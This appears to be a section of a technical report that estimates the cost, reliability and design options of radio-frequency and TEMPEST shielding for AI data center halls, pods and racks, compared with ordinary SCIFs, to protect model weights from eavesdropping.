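A US evaluation of electromagnetic-pulse shielding across the US Pacific Command may eventually provide evidence on how shields degrade. It began in December 2025 and was still under way in August 2026. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2026) comes from this evaluation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Presses DOD to Fix Decaying Infrastructure at Pacific Air Bases*, the inspectors found corrosion, mold and structural decline. Those conditions could damage a shield, but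 the findings concern the bases' infrastructure in general and do not include a count of failed shields.

In an earlier evaluation of ground-based missile-warning radars, the Department of Defense's inspector general recommended that the Air Force complete all scheduled pulse-protection projects, including their final verification tests. The inspector general lists this 2016 recommendation as still open (Department of Defense OIG, 2018). The recommendation includes no measurements of decay, and the full evaluation is available only with redactions.

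The lack of public data on failure rates weakens any claim about long-term performance. A successful test is good evidence that a shield worked on that day, at the frequencies and places tested. Without a failure rate, outsiders can't calculate the odds that it will still provide 100 dB after ten years, so any promise that it will rests on the design and the owner's maintenance. Nor can anyone show from public data whether these maintenance intervals are too long or wastefully short.

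One hall would take years to fill the gap. If it had four doors and all of them passed every quarterly test for two years, that would be 32 tests without a failure. Assuming the tests were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9 percent per door per quarter, at 95 percent confidence, or about three failures every two years across the four doors.

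## Cost evidence: shielded halls compared with ordinary SCIFs

Shielding the reference hall would probably cost between $9 million and $32 million. That is at least ten times as much per square foot of floor as foil shielding in an ordinary SCIF, but only about 2 to 8 percent of the price of the hall with its computers. The range is wide because there seem to be no published current prices for large shields, so most of the estimate is based on government figures 14 to 47 years old and on assumptions about parts such as power filters.

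### What a welded building cost in 1980

IIT Research Institute made the most detailed public cost estimate, for a one-story concrete command building 60 feet wide, 200 feet long and 20 feet high. The building would have a welded lining of 11-gauge steel, about 3 mm thick, and seven shielded doors. The estimate uses Chicago prices from December 1979.

| Design | Construction | With testing and 20 years' upkeep |
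|---|---|---|
| New building, welded shield outside | $875,000 | $1,061,000 |
| New building, welded shield inside | $910,000 | $1,096,000 |
| Existing building, interior walls replaced | $1,455,000 | $1,641,000 |
| Existing building, interior walls kept | $1,750,000 | $1,936,000 |
| New building, thin sheets fastened with pins | $340,000 | $526,000 |

In its summary, the institute puts the cost of "shield construction and quality assurance" for a new building at slightly over $1 million. The sums match only if quality assurance includes 20 years of upkeep as well as testing, so the construction itself cost about $0.9 million.

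The summary also puts a retrofit at about 50 percent more, or about twice as much if the interior walls stay. On the full totals, the second increase is closer to 80 percent. The retrofit estimates include demolition and completely new heating, electrical and plumbing systems, so not all of the extra money goes into the shield. Keeping the interior walls is expensive because welders have to cover both sides of every one.

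Labor makes up most of the cost of a welded shield. For the outside version, ironworkers would need 29,365 hours on site, more than nine hours per square meter of shield. Their wages make up 73 percent of the direct cost, and shielding materials make up 18 percent. The institute had planned to price shields of 30, 60 and 100 dB separately, but thinner steel is too hard to weld on site, so all three would have used the same sheets. An owner who chooses welding therefore saves little by asking for less shielding.

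The cheapest design avoids most of the welding. Workers would fire about 85,000 pins through overlapping galvanized sheets into the concrete behind, then spray the seams with molten zinc. Nobody had tested a building made this way, and the institute worried that heavy or shifting loads would crack the zinc in the floor. An AI hall would need a welded floor to carry its racks. That would add about $100,000, but the shield would still cost about half as much as the fully welded version.

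Upkeep came to $142,500 over 20 years, or less than 1 percent of the construction cost each year. About $110,500 of it was for inspecting, cleaning, testing and replacing doors.

The estimate leaves out architects' fees, repairs to bad seams, and the filters and surge arresters in the room where cables enter. Omitting the filters was minor for a building whose power arrived through one four-inch conduit, but it would be serious for a 10 MW hall. The institute also says that testing a large shielded building with a simulated nuclear pulse would have cost about $500,000 in 1975, more than half the price of the shield, though an AI hall wouldn't need that test.

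### What an ordinary SCIF has

Many SCIFs have no radio shielding at all. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rule for these rooms, leaves the decision to a specialist called a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority. *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, from the Society of American Military Engineers, lists distance, shielding and filtering among the specialist's options. A room deep inside a guarded site may need no shield because a listener can't get close enough. The owner's other costs are mostly for physical security, such as soundproof walls, a heavy door, alarms and access control.

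If the specialist does ask for shielding, it is often a layer of foil. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article in *In Compliance*, a trade magazine for electromagnetic engineers, describes the construction details in the ICD 705 standards. Builders put foil between layers of drywall and fold it 6 to 8 inches onto the floor and ceiling. Most of the floor and ceiling is left unshielded, so the room can't reach the 100 dB at 10 GHz that NSA 94-106 requires. To meet that requirement, it needs shielding on all six sides, better doors, and filters.

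DAVIS Construction's guide *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) lists similar materials: copper or aluminum foil, conductive tape and sealant, and shielding film for windows. Steel sheet of 26 gauge (about 0.45 mm) can replace or supplement the foil. The guide also gives a 40 dB requirement, but no public official text seems to set that figure.

Foil partitions provide far less protection than some descriptions of SCIFs suggest. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026), written by a facility security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, calls a properly built SCIF "immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping techniques". In Compliance warns that projects become confused when they cite both ICD 705 and NSA 94-106. An AI company that orders "SCIF-level shielding" could end up with foil on four walls, so its contract should state the attenuation in decibels and the frequencies it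 covers.

The government has been moving toward more shielding, though not steadily. According to the SCIF builder Adamo Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a memo in November 2022 requiring shielding in all SCIFs, then withdrew the memo four days later. Since July 2023, the Navy has required shielding in new and renovated SCIFs. In January 2025, the Director of National Intelligence required all SCIFs to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028.

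Lawyers and property advisers then gave conflicting accounts of the rules. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, told landlords that a new ICD 705 required shielding in walls, ceilings and doors, and that many existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild. However, Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) reports that a memo of May 4, 2026 dropped the compliance plans behind the 2028 timeline. Version 1.5.1 of NCSC's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) still applies, and a revision is on its way. Cushman & Wakefield's account is probably the better guide to what builders must do now, though the lawyers may have described future requirements.

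ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record an industry representative's warning that a new TEMPEST risk tool would push companies into expensive retrofits, because the draft tended to rate every case "high risk". If the government adopts the tool in that form, shielded SCIFs will become more common and the cost difference between an ordinary SCIF and a shielded hall will shrink.

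### What a SCIF costs

Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, a trade article, gives an average SCIF cost of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Adamo Security's *The top factors and applications that increase the price* puts the average at $600 to $750, falling below $300 for a room of about 8,000 square feet. Larger rooms cost less per square foot because every SCIF needs a design, an alarm system, access control and a special door, and a larger room spreads those costs over more floor area. Both sources give rough trade figures, Adamo sells SCIFs, and neither source separates shielding from other costs.

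USACE's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), a government budgeting tool, separates the cost of shielding from other SCIF costs. Planners multiply the price of ordinary office space by a set of factors to find the extra cost of a SCIF. The TEMPEST factor is 1.00 if the room needs shielding and 0.30 if it only needs soundproofing. The example is a 7,500-square-foot SCIF in the United States, with office space at $252.40 per square foot.

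| Extra cost per square foot, 2012 | Without shielding | With shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | $202 | $379 |
| Security administration | $227 | $252 |
| Total | $429 | $631 |

Shielding adds $177 per square foot to construction, or 70 percent of the price of the office space. In the unshielded room, security administration, which includes people who watch the building work, costs more than the additional construction. An AI company worried about top intelligence services would need similar supervision, because a worker could hide a transmitter in the hall before the shield was finished.

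USACE let the guidance expire in 2014, and it gives no decibel level for the shielding. It was meant for early budgets, so planners were supposed to replace its estimates once they had a design.

### Updating the old prices

Current government prices for shielding would be better, but they are hard to find. DoD (2026) bases each new-construction price in its facilities pricing guide on at least three recent contract awards for that type of building. Shielded computer halls are probably too rare to provide that many. The public contracts for large shielded facilities don't price the shield separately.

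The remaining option is to update old prices. *TEMPEST-Shielded Facilities* gives 1985 prices for bolted panels and for foil or thin sheet. For the next table, we assume that US construction prices have risen fivefold since 1979 and 3.5-fold since 1985. The reference hall has about 50,400 square feet of shield.

| Shield type | Original price per square foot of shield | Price today | Reference hall |
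|---|---|---|---|
| Foil or thin sheet, without doors | $6 to $20 (1985) | $21 to $70 | $1.1 million to $3.5 million |
| Bolted panels, with doors | $28 to $39 (1985) | $98 to $137 | $4.9 million to $6.9 million |
| Welded steel, with doors | $26 (1979) | $132 | $6.7 million |

The higher panel price includes the 40 percent that the Army allowed for custom rooms larger than the standard sizes. Even those rooms were probably much smaller than the reference hall. The multipliers are also rough, since welders' wages and the prices of steel and specialist parts may not have risen at the same rate as construction costs in general.

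Foil is less of a bargain than it looks in the table. The $6 price covers only the shielding subcontractor's work, not the rest of the wall. The Army estimated complete construction at $20, excluding doors and interior finish. TEMPEST Inc., a Virginia shielding firm, says foil takes almost as much labor as bolted panels, and the owner still has to buy shielded doors and vents. The tape also peels as it ages, and the room starts to leak radio-frequency energy.

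Two other figures give some confidence in the panel and welded prices. If office construction now costs 1.8 times as much as in 2012, the USACE factor adds about $318 per square foot of floor for shielding, or $6.2 million for the reference hall. That is within the range for panels, although the factor was meant for offices, which have lower ceilings and use far less power.

The other check is the Texas operations center. If panel prices doubled between 1985 and 2014, its 10,405 square meters of shield would have cost $6 million to $9 million, or 16 to 22 percent of the building's estimated $40 million cost. That share is plausible for a building whose shield was one of its main features, but it can't confirm the shielding cost estimate.

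Buyers of panels also get conflicting advice about how much shielding to specify. TEMPEST Inc. suggests 80 dB instead of 100 dB, because a builder may spend a lot of time and money on the last 5 dB and will charge for the risk. The Army recommended specifying the manufacturer's full advertised rating, even for a 50 dB room, because the extra margin costs little and allows for wear. If 80 dB is enough, an owner can follow both recommendations by ordering panels designed for 100 dB and requiring 80 dB in the acceptance test.

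### An estimate for the reference hall

The low case uses bolted panels at the standard price, 20 filter cabinets and a cluster that fits inside one hall. The high case uses welded steel, 40 cabinets, separate warm and cool water circuits, and enough fiber for the cluster to train jointly with other halls. Its welding cost is based on IIT Research Institute's hours for the inside shield, scaled up to about 50,600 and priced at $150 an hour, which is plausible for skilled welders on a secure site.

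| Item | Low case | High case | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell with ordinary doors | $4.9 million | $10.6 million | Army panel price from 1985; welding hours from 1980 at an assumed wage |
| Power filters | $1.5 million | $8.0 million | Assumed $75,000 or $200,000 per installed cabinet |
| Water pipes | $0.3 million | $1.6 million | Assumed $10,000 for each of 26 crossings, or $40,000 for each of 40 |
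| Air vents and fiber tubes | $0.1 million | $0.7 million | Assumed |
| Delivery door and vestibule | $0.2 million | $0.8 million | Assumed |
| Inspection and testing | $0.5 million | $1.6 million | Hours estimated earlier, at assumed rates |
| One-meter gap around the shield | None | $1.0 million | Assumed $500 per square foot of extra building |
| Design and contingency | $1.1 million | $7.8 million | DoD planning factors; assumed 32 percent |
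| Total | $8.6 million | $32.1 million | |

The shell is the largest item in both cases, at 57 percent of the low total and 33 percent of the high one. Its price is the best supported, though only by old figures. Filters are the second-largest physical item, and their price is little more than a guess because manufacturers' catalogs give ratings in amperes and decibels but no prices. Filters also add more to the difference between the two totals than any other part, so an owner could narrow the estimate considerably by asking two or three filter manufacturers for quotes.

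For testing, the low case assumes two rounds of antenna measurements up to 1 GHz by a crew costing $400 an hour. The high case assumes three rounds, to allow for a failed test, up to 10 GHz at $800 an hour. IIT Research Institute's figures for inspection and testing, scaled up to the hall and to today's prices, come to only $0.3 million. Its testers would have used a few frequencies, none above 100 MHz.

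DoD adds 9 percent to the cost of most buildings for planning and design, and another 5 percent for contingencies. The low case uses both factors. They suit buildings that contractors have put up many times, so 5 percent is optimistic for what may be the first shielded AI hall of its kind. The high case allows 10 percent for design and 20 percent for contingencies, which could still be too little if the shield fails its first test badly.

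The shell's cost depends on the hall's size, while the cost of filters and pipes depends mostly on how much power the hall uses. Putting 20 MW in the same hall would double the cost of the filters and pipes but leave the shell's cost unchanged. The shield's cost per megawatt would then fall from $0.9–3.2 million to $0.5–2.2 million. In the high case, the filters would cost more than the shell. Denser racks therefore make shielding cheaper per unit of computing, as long as the filters and pipes still fit in the walls.

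### Yearly upkeep

A reasonable range for upkeep is $0.3 million to $1.5 million a year. The low figure covers one technician, spare parts and occasional outside testing. The high figure covers four technicians at $200,000 each, a full round of antenna tests every year, and frequent replacement of door seals.

Over 20 years, upkeep adds up to between $6 million and $30 million, or 70 to 90 percent of the cost of building the shield. IIT Research Institute estimated upkeep at only 16 percent of construction cost. It priced routine work at $10 an hour, a third of what it allowed for inspecting welds, and planned only spot checks of the shielding every six months. An AI hall also needs tests and new door seals much more often.

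The $3.5 million contract to maintain and monitor the shields at Clear gives one of the few public prices for this work. If it covered five years, it would come to $700,000 a year, in the middle of the range. But it covers several buildings in a remote part of Alaska, so the comparison is loose.

### How the hall compares with a SCIF

We compare the hall with an ordinary SCIF, which we assume is a square room of 5,000 square feet with 10-foot ceilings, foil on its walls and an electrical load of 10 watts per square foot, or 50 kW.

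| | Per square foot of floor | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Shield of the reference hall | $440 to $1,660 | $0.9 million to $3.2 million |
| Foil in the SCIF | $12 to $40 | $1.2 million to $4.0 million |
| Whole SCIF at trade prices | $350 to $1,000 | $35 million to $100 million |

Per square foot of floor, the hall's shield costs at least 11 times as much as the foil, and about as much as an entire SCIF. The hall needs steel on all six sides, or 2.6 square feet of shield per square foot of floor. The foil covers only the walls, or less than 0.6 square feet per square foot of floor. The hall also needs filters for thousands of amperes, which in the high case cost over $400 per square foot alone.

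Per megawatt, however, the hall's complete shield costs about the same as the foil, because an office uses so little power. A SCIF full of computers is a fairer comparison than an office. At trade prices for SCIFs, the 4,400-square-foot data center that Page renovated would cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million, or $1.9 million to $5.3 million per megawatt of cooling. Those prices would cover the whole secure room, and computer rooms usually cost more to build than offices.

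An AI company planning its budget should use the cost per megawatt, because it is buying computing capacity. The cost per square foot is more useful for checking a builder's quote.

### How the shield compares with the computers inside

In 1980, a welded shield cost almost twice as much as the building around it, partly because the building was inexpensive. IIT Research Institute put the unshielded building at $475,000, or $39.50 per square foot, including its heating, plumbing and electrical systems.

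An AI hall is far more expensive than an ordinary SCIF. Suppose the building costs $12 million per megawatt, including power and cooling equipment, and the computers cost $30 million per megawatt. These are round assumptions, and chip prices change quickly. The reference hall would then cost $120 million and its computers $300 million, or about $21,700 per square foot in total. The shield would add 7 to 27 percent to the cost of the building alone, or 2 to 8 percent to the combined cost of the building and computers.

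The shield can cost far more than a SCIF's and still be a small part of the budget, because the steel costs the same whether the room holds desks or $300 million of chips. The shield should also outlast the computers. Over 20 years, an owner who replaces them every four years would buy five sets for $1.5 billion at today's prices. Building and maintaining the shield over that period would cost $15 million to $62 million, or 1 to 4 percent of the combined cost.

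The shield's small share of the budget doesn't prove that it is worth buying. The $32 million in the high case would also pay for 20 security specialists for four years, at $400,000 a year each. If thieves are more likely to get the weights through software flaws or dishonest employees, hiring the specialists may be a better use of the money. A company should probably have strong defenses against those attacks before it spends this much on preventing radio leaks.

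### The cost of delay

If the shield delays the hall's opening, the idle computers could cost more than the shield. The $300 million cost of the computers, spread over four years, is $6.25 million a month whether they run or not. The building's cost, spread over 20 years, adds about $0.5 million a month. At $6.75 million a month, a delay of five and a half weeks costs as much as the shield in the low case, and a delay of nearly five months costs as much as the shield in the high case.

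An owner could avoid part of this loss by ordering the racks later, but would still lose the use of the hall. If 6,000 chips could each earn $3 an hour, a month's delay would mean $13 million in lost revenue.

Welding causes delay because 50,600 hours of work takes 40 workers about 32 weeks at 40 hours a week. Some of it can overlap with other work on the site, but the racks can't be installed until the welding is finished. In the estimate, a welded shell costs $5.7 million more than one made of panels, less than a month's delay would cost. The faster assembly of panels may therefore matter more than their lower price.

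Testing can also delay the opening. Four crews can finish a round of antenna measurements almost eight weeks sooner than one crew for about the same number of paid hours, which is worth about $12 million if the computers would otherwise sit idle. Each week of repairs after a failed test costs about $1.6 million in idle equipment, so it makes sense to keep welders on site until the shield passes.

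Later shutdowns cost just as much. If a full retest stops the computers for three weeks, the operator loses about $4.7 million, roughly three times the highest estimate for a year's upkeep. Doing the retest after one set of racks is removed and before the next is installed avoids that loss.

Accreditation for government work could cause a much longer delay. At the March 2026 meeting recorded by ISOO, the industry representative said accreditation of secure facilities was taking 12 to 18 months. Cushman & Wakefield allows 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. If the finished hall sat idle for a year awaiting accreditation, the delay would cost $81 million, two and a half times the high estimate for the shield. A company that only wants to protect its own model weights doesn't need accreditation, and one that does could run less sensitive work in the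 hall while it waits, if the accrediting agency agrees.

Retrofitting an operating hall would combine most of these costs. In the 1980 estimates, construction cost 60 percent more for the cheaper retrofit than for a new shielded building, partly because contractors had to replace the heating, power and plumbing. In an AI hall those systems cost tens of millions of dollars, and the owner would have to move the racks out while welders worked. Six months without the computers would cost about $40 million, more than the whole shield in the high case. A company that thinks it may need a shield during the building's life should therefore decide before construction starts.

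## Proposals: shielding the building, the hall, the pod or the rack

Thiergart and colleagues also want AI companies to decide early. Their draft SL5 standard covers only measures that take years to plan, such as construction, because companies can't add them at short notice. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of security engineers from AI labs, government specialists and data center operators. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of choosing to. Welding the reference hall's shell would take 40 workers about 32 weeks, so a company that hadn't started before choosing SL5 would miss the six-month target even before testing began.

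### Two layers of metal in the SL5 draft

Under the draft, every machine with a network path to protected information must be inside a Red Zone. A Red Zone is fully enclosed by walls, floor and ceiling, and has radio shielding, its own power conditioning and no wireless devices. The computers that train or run the most sensitive models must also be in shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, so their signals would have to get through two layers of metal.

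Red Zones can include offices and computer halls. An office for 200 researchers, at 10 square meters each, would cover 2,000 square meters, more than the reference hall. It would need much smaller power filters, but people would use its doors all day. The draft calls for a vestibule with interlocked doors at every entrance, so that nobody can follow an authorized person in. If those doors were shielded, the vestibule would also keep the shield closed as people pass through.

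The draft refers builders to ICD 705 for the outer shield and gives no decibel figure for it, so a company could end up with only foil around the hall and 100 dB racks inside it. The rack requirement comes from NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), which predates 100 kW racks by decades.

An appendix lists what the task force has yet to settle about physical security:

- whether the racks need the full NSA specification or a reduced one
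- whether the machines that hold weights need separation by rack, by room or by building
- which TEMPEST zone classification should apply to Red Zones
- how to isolate power, cooling and fire protection that several Red Zones share
- whether a company can meaningfully accredit its own site

Racks with a lower shielding specification might be enough inside a good outer shield. If no conductor runs untreated through both layers, their attenuations roughly add, so 60 dB racks in a 50 dB hall could provide about 110 dB. But power cables and coolant pipes have to cross both layers, and poor treatment at either crossing loses much of the benefit.

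Self-accreditation looks like the weakest part of the draft. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager can approve a Red Zone, even though each week of repairs to the reference hall would cost the company $1.6 million in idle equipment. An independent test crew would cost little by comparison.

### The shielded racks on sale

The draft's rack requirement is hard to meet with AI hardware. TechTarget's *7,536 kW, Tier III, IEC, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters* (2026) presents a reference design that allows up to 142 kW per rack for Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 NVL72 racks. Makers of shielded racks seem to publish heat limits no higher than 10 kW.

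That figure comes from Enconnex's *ECX-RF DevShield Defense Shield Cabinet*, a manual for a cabinet with honeycomb vents and ten fans. Its two standard power feeds supply about 5 kW each, so a 10 kW load would use both and leave no backup. The cabinet holds up to 680 kg, less than half the weight of a 1.5-tonne AI rack. For smaller loads, Trusted Systems sells a safe with a TEMPEST enclosure inside and a heat exchanger that removes about 1.2 kW.

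Other makers offer more shielding or liquid cooling but give no heat limit. ETS-Lindgren advertises up to 100 dB of shielding at 10 GHz for its *5260 Shielded Rack Enclosure (SRE)* (2026) and also has a lower-rated model (2026). Its *Red Edge EMP Enclosure* supports liquid cooling and can have TEMPEST filters. Kform's *Rogue RF Shielded Rack* can have cooling units beside the rack or in its rear door.

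| Product | Shielding, according to the maker | Cooling | Heat limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Systems container | TEMPEST enclosure, no level found | Heat exchanger | 1.2 kW |
| Enconnex cabinet | 85 dB at 2.45 and 5.3 GHz | Fans | 10 kW |
| ETS-Lindgren 5260 | Up to 100 dB at 10 GHz | Optional fans | None found |
| ETS-Lindgren 5261 | 80 dB at 5 GHz, 60 dB at 10 GHz | None found | None found |
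| ETS-Lindgren Red Edge | At least 80 dB up to 10 GHz | Air or liquid | None found |
| Kform Rogue | Designed to NSA 94-106 | Fans, in-row or rear-door units | None found |

Kform says that hyperscale data centers use its racks extensively, but it doesn't name any of them or say how much power the equipment in the racks uses. The racks could hold network or security equipment, which uses far less power than AI chips.

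Water-cooled doors can remove enough heat. Supermicro (2026) announced rear-door heat exchangers rated at up to 120 kW, but did not claim that they provide shielding. Getting the water through the rack's shield is harder. In the reference hall, 5 m of water-filled metal pipe absorbs the higher frequencies, but a rack has no room for that unless the pipe is coiled. Without it, narrow tubes would have to block those frequencies on their own. A 100 kW rack would need about 48 tubes, each 5 mm wide, for each direction of flow to block 2.6 GHz, or about 710 tubes only 1.3 mm wide to block 10 GHz. If a set of tubes clogged, the rack would quickly overheat.

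A shielded cabinet with its own internal 19-inch rack also doesn't suit the way AI racks are delivered. ASHRAE, the engineering society for heating and cooling, describes specialist firms that assemble and test complete racks before delivery, and it expects densities to rise above 400 kW per rack. The buyer would need a cabinet large enough for a finished rack to roll into, or a firm willing to assemble the computers inside the cabinet.

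Enconnex makes waveguides that split lengthwise, so an installer can close one around a finished fiber cable whose connectors are too wide to fit through the tube. Enconnex rates the narrowest, with a 9.5 mm bore, at 100 dB up to 18 GHz. An empty tube of that width has a cutoff of about 18.5 GHz, but glass filling the bore would lower it to about 9 GHz. A buyer who needs protection to 10 GHz should have the tube tested with the cable inside.

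### Sheet metal around eight racks

MIRI considered 100 dB enclosures for AI racks but decided against them because the airflow, thick power cables and many fiber links would need complex treatment. Its May 2026 proposal for verifying AI agreements instead uses a cheaper enclosure around a pod of eight racks, which an owner could add to an existing data center.

The enclosure has at least five metal sides, with the floor optional, and doors for maintenance. More sheet metal separates the racks. Cables, water and air pass through ducts with at least two right-angle bends, and honeycomb covers some openings. One pod needs about 68 square meters of steel 1 mm thick, which weighs 534 kg and costs $310 to $445 before cutting and joining.

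Bends give less protection than narrow tubes. A square metal duct 30 cm wide has a cutoff frequency of 0.5 GHz, so a 2.6 GHz signal can travel along it and reflect around the corners. MIRI relies on monitoring equipment and inspections to make up for such weaknesses.

MIRI estimates that parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per pod, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of eight racks at $4 million each. The estimate includes power filters and monitoring electronics and assumes mass production for worldwide use. The main uncertainty is the cost of the filters, because manufacturers build most of them by hand to order. For its low estimate, MIRI priced a filter's main components and doubled the total to allow for assembly and testing.

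Pods built to a full TEMPEST specification would probably cost more than MIRI's highest figure. An 800 kW pod draws about 960 amperes at 480 volts, so with two feeds it needs two large filter cabinets. At the reference hall's assumed price of $75,000 to $200,000 per installed cabinet, the filters alone would cost $150,000 to $400,000. Those prices are also rough, and mass production could lower them.

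The design's low cost should make it more politically acceptable. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, builds on the pod proposal. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a retrofit only if it costs less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The reference hall's shield would cost 3 to 11 percent of the $300 million spent on its computers. Cankaya also treats guards and controlled access as a precondition, so the enclosure is not sufficient by itself and its price is only part of the total cost.

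MIRI's proposal is based on three weeks of research, and no prototype seems to exist yet. MIRI expects governments would want to build one and attack it before trusting the design.

### What a leak of kilobits per second would give a thief

The pod design accepts leaks of a few kilobits per second. MIRI can tolerate this because it is guarding against a data center owner who loses if inspectors catch a single violation. A thief, however, needs to succeed only once, and one who only listens for leaked signals gives the monitors nothing to detect.

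| What leaks | Size in bits | Time at 5 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 0.05 seconds |
| 50 pages of plain text | 1.2 million | 4 minutes |
| Model with 70 billion weights, 8 bits each | 560 billion | 3.5 years |
| One terabyte of weights | 8 trillion | 51 years |

The limit therefore protects quite well against direct copying of the weights, but it does not usefully protect a key. It also does little to protect research secrets, which RAND warned in July 2026 can leak through low-bandwidth channels.

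These times apply if something inside the pod is deliberately transmitting at the highest rate the design allows. Accidental emissions would reveal a key much more slowly, if at all. The SL5 draft would make deliberate transmission harder by having the AI chips that handle weights run only signed code, but it also lists compromised suppliers and insiders among the threats.

For a 256-bit key to take a year to leak, the rate would have to fall from 5 kilobits per second to one bit every 34 hours, a reduction by a factor of about 600 million. When a signal is far weaker than the noise around it, its maximum data rate is proportional to its power, so this reduction takes about 88 dB of extra attenuation. That is close to the difference between an ordinary metal box and a shield built to the NSA specification, so the cheap pod can't replace such a shield for preventing key theft.

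### Comparing the four boundaries

The next table compares the four places to put a shield around the reference hall's 100 racks. The building's shield area is taken from the Texas operations center, a plausible size for a hall with offices and equipment rooms. In this comparison, the pods have steel floors, and each rack's box is 0.8 m wide, 1.4 m deep and 2.4 m high. The cluster trains as a single system, with eight fibers per link. People open the building's doors 400 times a day and the hall's 100 times, and a technician visits each rack once a week.

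| | Building | Hall | 13 pods | 100 racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield area | 10,400 m² | 4,680 m² | about 1,100 m² | about 1,300 m² |
| Sets of power filters, two feeds | 20 or more | 20 | 26 | 200 |
| Water crossings | 26, plus plumbing | 26 | 26 | 200 |
| Fiber cables | 21 | 21 | about 2,100 | at least 2,100 |
| Door openings per week | 2,800 | 700 | 200 | 100 |
| Testing | Largest job, around occupied rooms | 420 antenna positions | about 20 positions per pod | Mostly at the factory |
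| Equipment behind one failed shield | Everything | 10 MW | 800 kW | 100 kW |

Shielding pods instead of the whole hall saves steel because most of the aisles and all the space above the racks stay outside the shield. Shielding each rack separately would take more steel than shielding pods, since 100 separate racks have more surface than 13 groups of eight. A pod is also easier to build than a hall-sized shield because it has no 30 m roof to support and its panels can be made in a factory. It is small enough for NAVFAC's guide to welded rooms under 50 square meters, whose default requirement extends to 10 GHz.

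Power and water cross the pods' walls in about as many places as the hall's, but only if the electrical panel that divides power among the racks is inside each pod. One large cabinet per feed can then supply a pod, and one 10 cm pipe in each direction can cool it. MIRI's design puts the panel outside, so 64 power cables cross each enclosure's wall, or about 800 for the whole hall, and every live conductor in those cables would need a filter.

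The number of fiber crossings rises far more, because the network that links the racks during training now passes through the pods' walls. If each crossing had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a serious fault, the hall, with 67 crossings for power, water and fiber, would have a 6 percent chance of at least one such fault in a year. The 13 pods together would have an 88 percent chance. If each pod instead served users with a finished model on its own, it could use just two fiber cables, and the combined chance would fall to about 8 percent.

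Rack doors are opened least often, but each opening removes the rack's shielding entirely, as Enconnex warns its customers. If the hall's 100 weekly visits each lasted an hour and didn't overlap, one rack or another would be open for 100 of the week's 168 hours. An interlock could stop all computing in a rack before its door unlocks, which would reduce the hall's computing by about 0.6 percent. A pod large enough for a small vestibule would avoid the problem.

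Small enclosures are easier to take out of service for tests. Closing one pod for a week would cost about $125,000 in idle equipment, compared with $1.6 million for the hall. Racks can pass their first test at the factory, but they are too small for the 1998 military procedure, which requires an antenna 1 m from each wall. A measurement of 100 dB for a rack may therefore not be quite equivalent to the same measurement for a hall. The factory test also can't cover pipes and cables connected later.

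A failure in a small shield exposes less equipment, but not necessarily less secret information. MIRI points out that a modern rack has enough memory for more than two copies of the largest frontier models. An eavesdropper may also find a rack's signals easier to separate, because they come from only 72 chips instead of thousands. Shielding pods or racks separately therefore limits the cost of repairs more reliably than it limits the damage from a leak.

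### RAND's design for inference data centers

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that run finished models but don't train them. Its summary describes strict separation between systems, one-way data links and mathematical proofs that critical components work as intended, but not shielding. Shielding is also absent from the slides by Comer, who works at RAND, and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, on protecting an AI data center against a nation-state.

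The choices in those slides would nevertheless make a shield easier to build and maintain. They include fixed software, no networking, tight limits on deliveries and as few people on site as possible. Such a facility would need little fiber, and its doors would stay shut most of the time. Service would be intermittent, so testers could work while the computers were off. RAND says that companies could build the facilities it describes with proven technology, and it recommends detailed designs and prototypes. A prototype would be a good place to try a megawatt-scale shield, because far less would pass through it than in a busy training hall.

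### Shielding everything or only part

Partial shielding makes most sense for machines that hold long-lived encryption keys. These machines need little power, so an existing shielded cabinet could house them. ETS-Lindgren's *EMP Solutions for Data Centers* describes enclosures that meet NSA 94-106 and hold a full-height rack. The key servers could send the AI chips keys that work only for a short time or for a small part of the weights. The chips would still handle those keys outside the shield, but each stolen key would give an attacker less access.

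Partial shielding also suits companies with data centers already in use. Crews could put pods around the racks that run the most valuable models, one group at a time, without closing the whole hall. Since nobody has shown that an eavesdropper can steal frontier weights from outside a hall, spending a small amount on the most likely leaks is defensible.

The best argument for shielding the whole hall is that the owner doesn't have to know in advance which machines leak. The shield covers all the equipment inside it, including machines installed years later. Partial shielding depends on an accurate list of the machines that handle secrets, and that list changes whenever engineers move a job or install a switch. Research code and results pass through storage servers, network equipment and screens as well as AI chips, and even a slow leak could reveal a valuable idea.

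For a new hall that will train one model across all its racks, the full envelope is the better choice if the owner intends to meet SL5. It needs more steel than pods do, but the cluster's enormous internal network doesn't have to pass through the shield. Pods are more attractive for running trained models, provided they have proper filters and waveguides instead of MIRI's cheaper openings.

An owner who can't decide before construction could install only the floor shield, which is the hardest part to add later. At the updated price for welded steel, the reference hall's floor shield would cost about $2.6 million. Crews could later attach bolted panels to it, as in the Texas building, with less disruption than welding a complete shell around working racks. The original design would have to leave space for the panels along the walls and above the racks, and for the filter cabinets.
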